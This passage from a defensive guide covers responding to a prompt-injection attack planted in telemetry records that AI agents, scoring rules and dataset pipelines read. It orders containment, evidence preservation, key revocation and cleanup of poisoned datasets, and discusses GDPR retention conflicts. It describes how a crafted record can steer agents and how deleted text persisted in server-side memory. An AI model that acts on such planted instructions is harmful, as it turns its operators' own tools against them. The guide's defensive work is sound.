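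Some responses can be automatic. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The agency's separate guidance, *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), limits automated responses to actions that are pre-approved, narrow in scope and reversible. Pausing one agent meets those conditions, but revoking a production ingestion key does not, because telemetry may be lost before anyone notices and an attacker could trigger the revocation on purpose.

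### The response, in order

The order matters because some steps destroy evidence and others fail if the attacker still has access.

1. Stop the agents from acting. Disable every tool that can change something or send data out, and pause the rules that score conversations or add them to datasets. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, advises making forensic copies before containment. Disabling tools is a sensible exception, because it deletes nothing and the agent could do more damage while someone makes the copies. The team should leave the agent's session and memory intact for now.

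2. Keep the raw records. The team should copy the planted record as it arrived, the web server's logs, and the agent's complete prompts, outputs and tool calls, along with the model version and settings. As CoSAI points out, a model may answer the same input differently next time, so nobody can recreate a lost output reliably. The team should also suspend automatic deletion for these records and note who handles the copies. Investigators should read them as plain text and run any AI analysis tool in an isolated environment.

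3. Revoke keys. This includes the ingestion key that sent the record and every credential that an affected worker or agent could read. It has to happen before the restart, or the attacker can send the crafted record again. If the key is a public browser key, the team should disconnect its agents from that project instead.

4. Restart affected workers. The team should first install the fix and remove the crafted record from the queue, because an unpatched worker that processes it again will end up in the same state. After an attack like the one on Langfuse, the team also has to list the traces that became public in the affected period, make them private again, and check the access logs for downloads. If the logs don't go back far enough, it is safer to assume that someone read them.

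5. Find every reader of the record. The inventory of readers gives the places to search, including alert emails, support tickets, data warehouse exports, evaluators' own traces and any notes that an agent keeps between sessions. A search for the planted wording will miss summaries that paraphrase it, so the team should also follow the trace's identifier.

6. Review everything derived from the record. The team should check each change an agent made after reading it, have people rescore the affected conversations, and remove examples from datasets and prompts. If a model has already trained on them, the team needs to return to an earlier version or retrain.

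Rewinding an agent's conversation doesn't undo its file changes or the requests it has sent, as Shah and Kathrotia note. They also cite a study in which models kept their working memory on the server after a rewind, and the deleted text still changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. The team should therefore start a new session with a clean cache. Before switching the agent's tools back on, it should add the attack text to the acceptance test and rerun the test.

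CoSAI recommends quarterly discussion exercises. A practical version for telemetry is to plant a canary without warning and time how long the team takes to list every place it reached.

### Keeping evidence and deleting personal data

Investigators need the original text, which may include customers' names, addresses and complaints. Privacy law may require the company to delete that text when a customer asks, or when the company no longer has a good reason to keep it. This conflict starts before any incident, when a team decides what to record. A team that follows OpenTelemetry's default and records no message content has less personal data to protect, but it may be unable to show what an attacker planted.

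Deletion rules have exceptions. For example, the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, allows a company to refuse deletion where it needs the data for legal claims. That doesn't justify keeping every conversation indefinitely in case it matters later. A company can instead keep only the records connected to the incident, in a separate encrypted store that few people can read, and set a date for reviewing whether they are still necessary. All other records stay on their normal deletion schedule.

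Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing identifiers as keyed hashes, which nobody can recompute without a secret key. The team could hash suspicious messages the same way, so that after deleting a conversation it could still check whether another system holds an exact copy of one. It couldn't recover the wording from the hash, so it should also keep the attacker's sentence, with the customer's details removed where possible.

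Deletion requests also need a check, because an attacker with a customer account could ask the company to erase the conversation that contains the planted text. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends holding requests to delete logs or audit records until a person has approved them. The reviewer can then compare the request with open incidents, though the company must still answer the customer by the legal deadline.

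Under the GDPR, a company generally has 72 hours from discovering a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Other laws may apply to banks, hospitals and critical infrastructure. CoSAI advises involving legal counsel and removing personal data from any incident report the company shares. The team should agree with its lawyers in advance on retention periods and the conditions for suspending deletion, because the relevant traces may expire within days.
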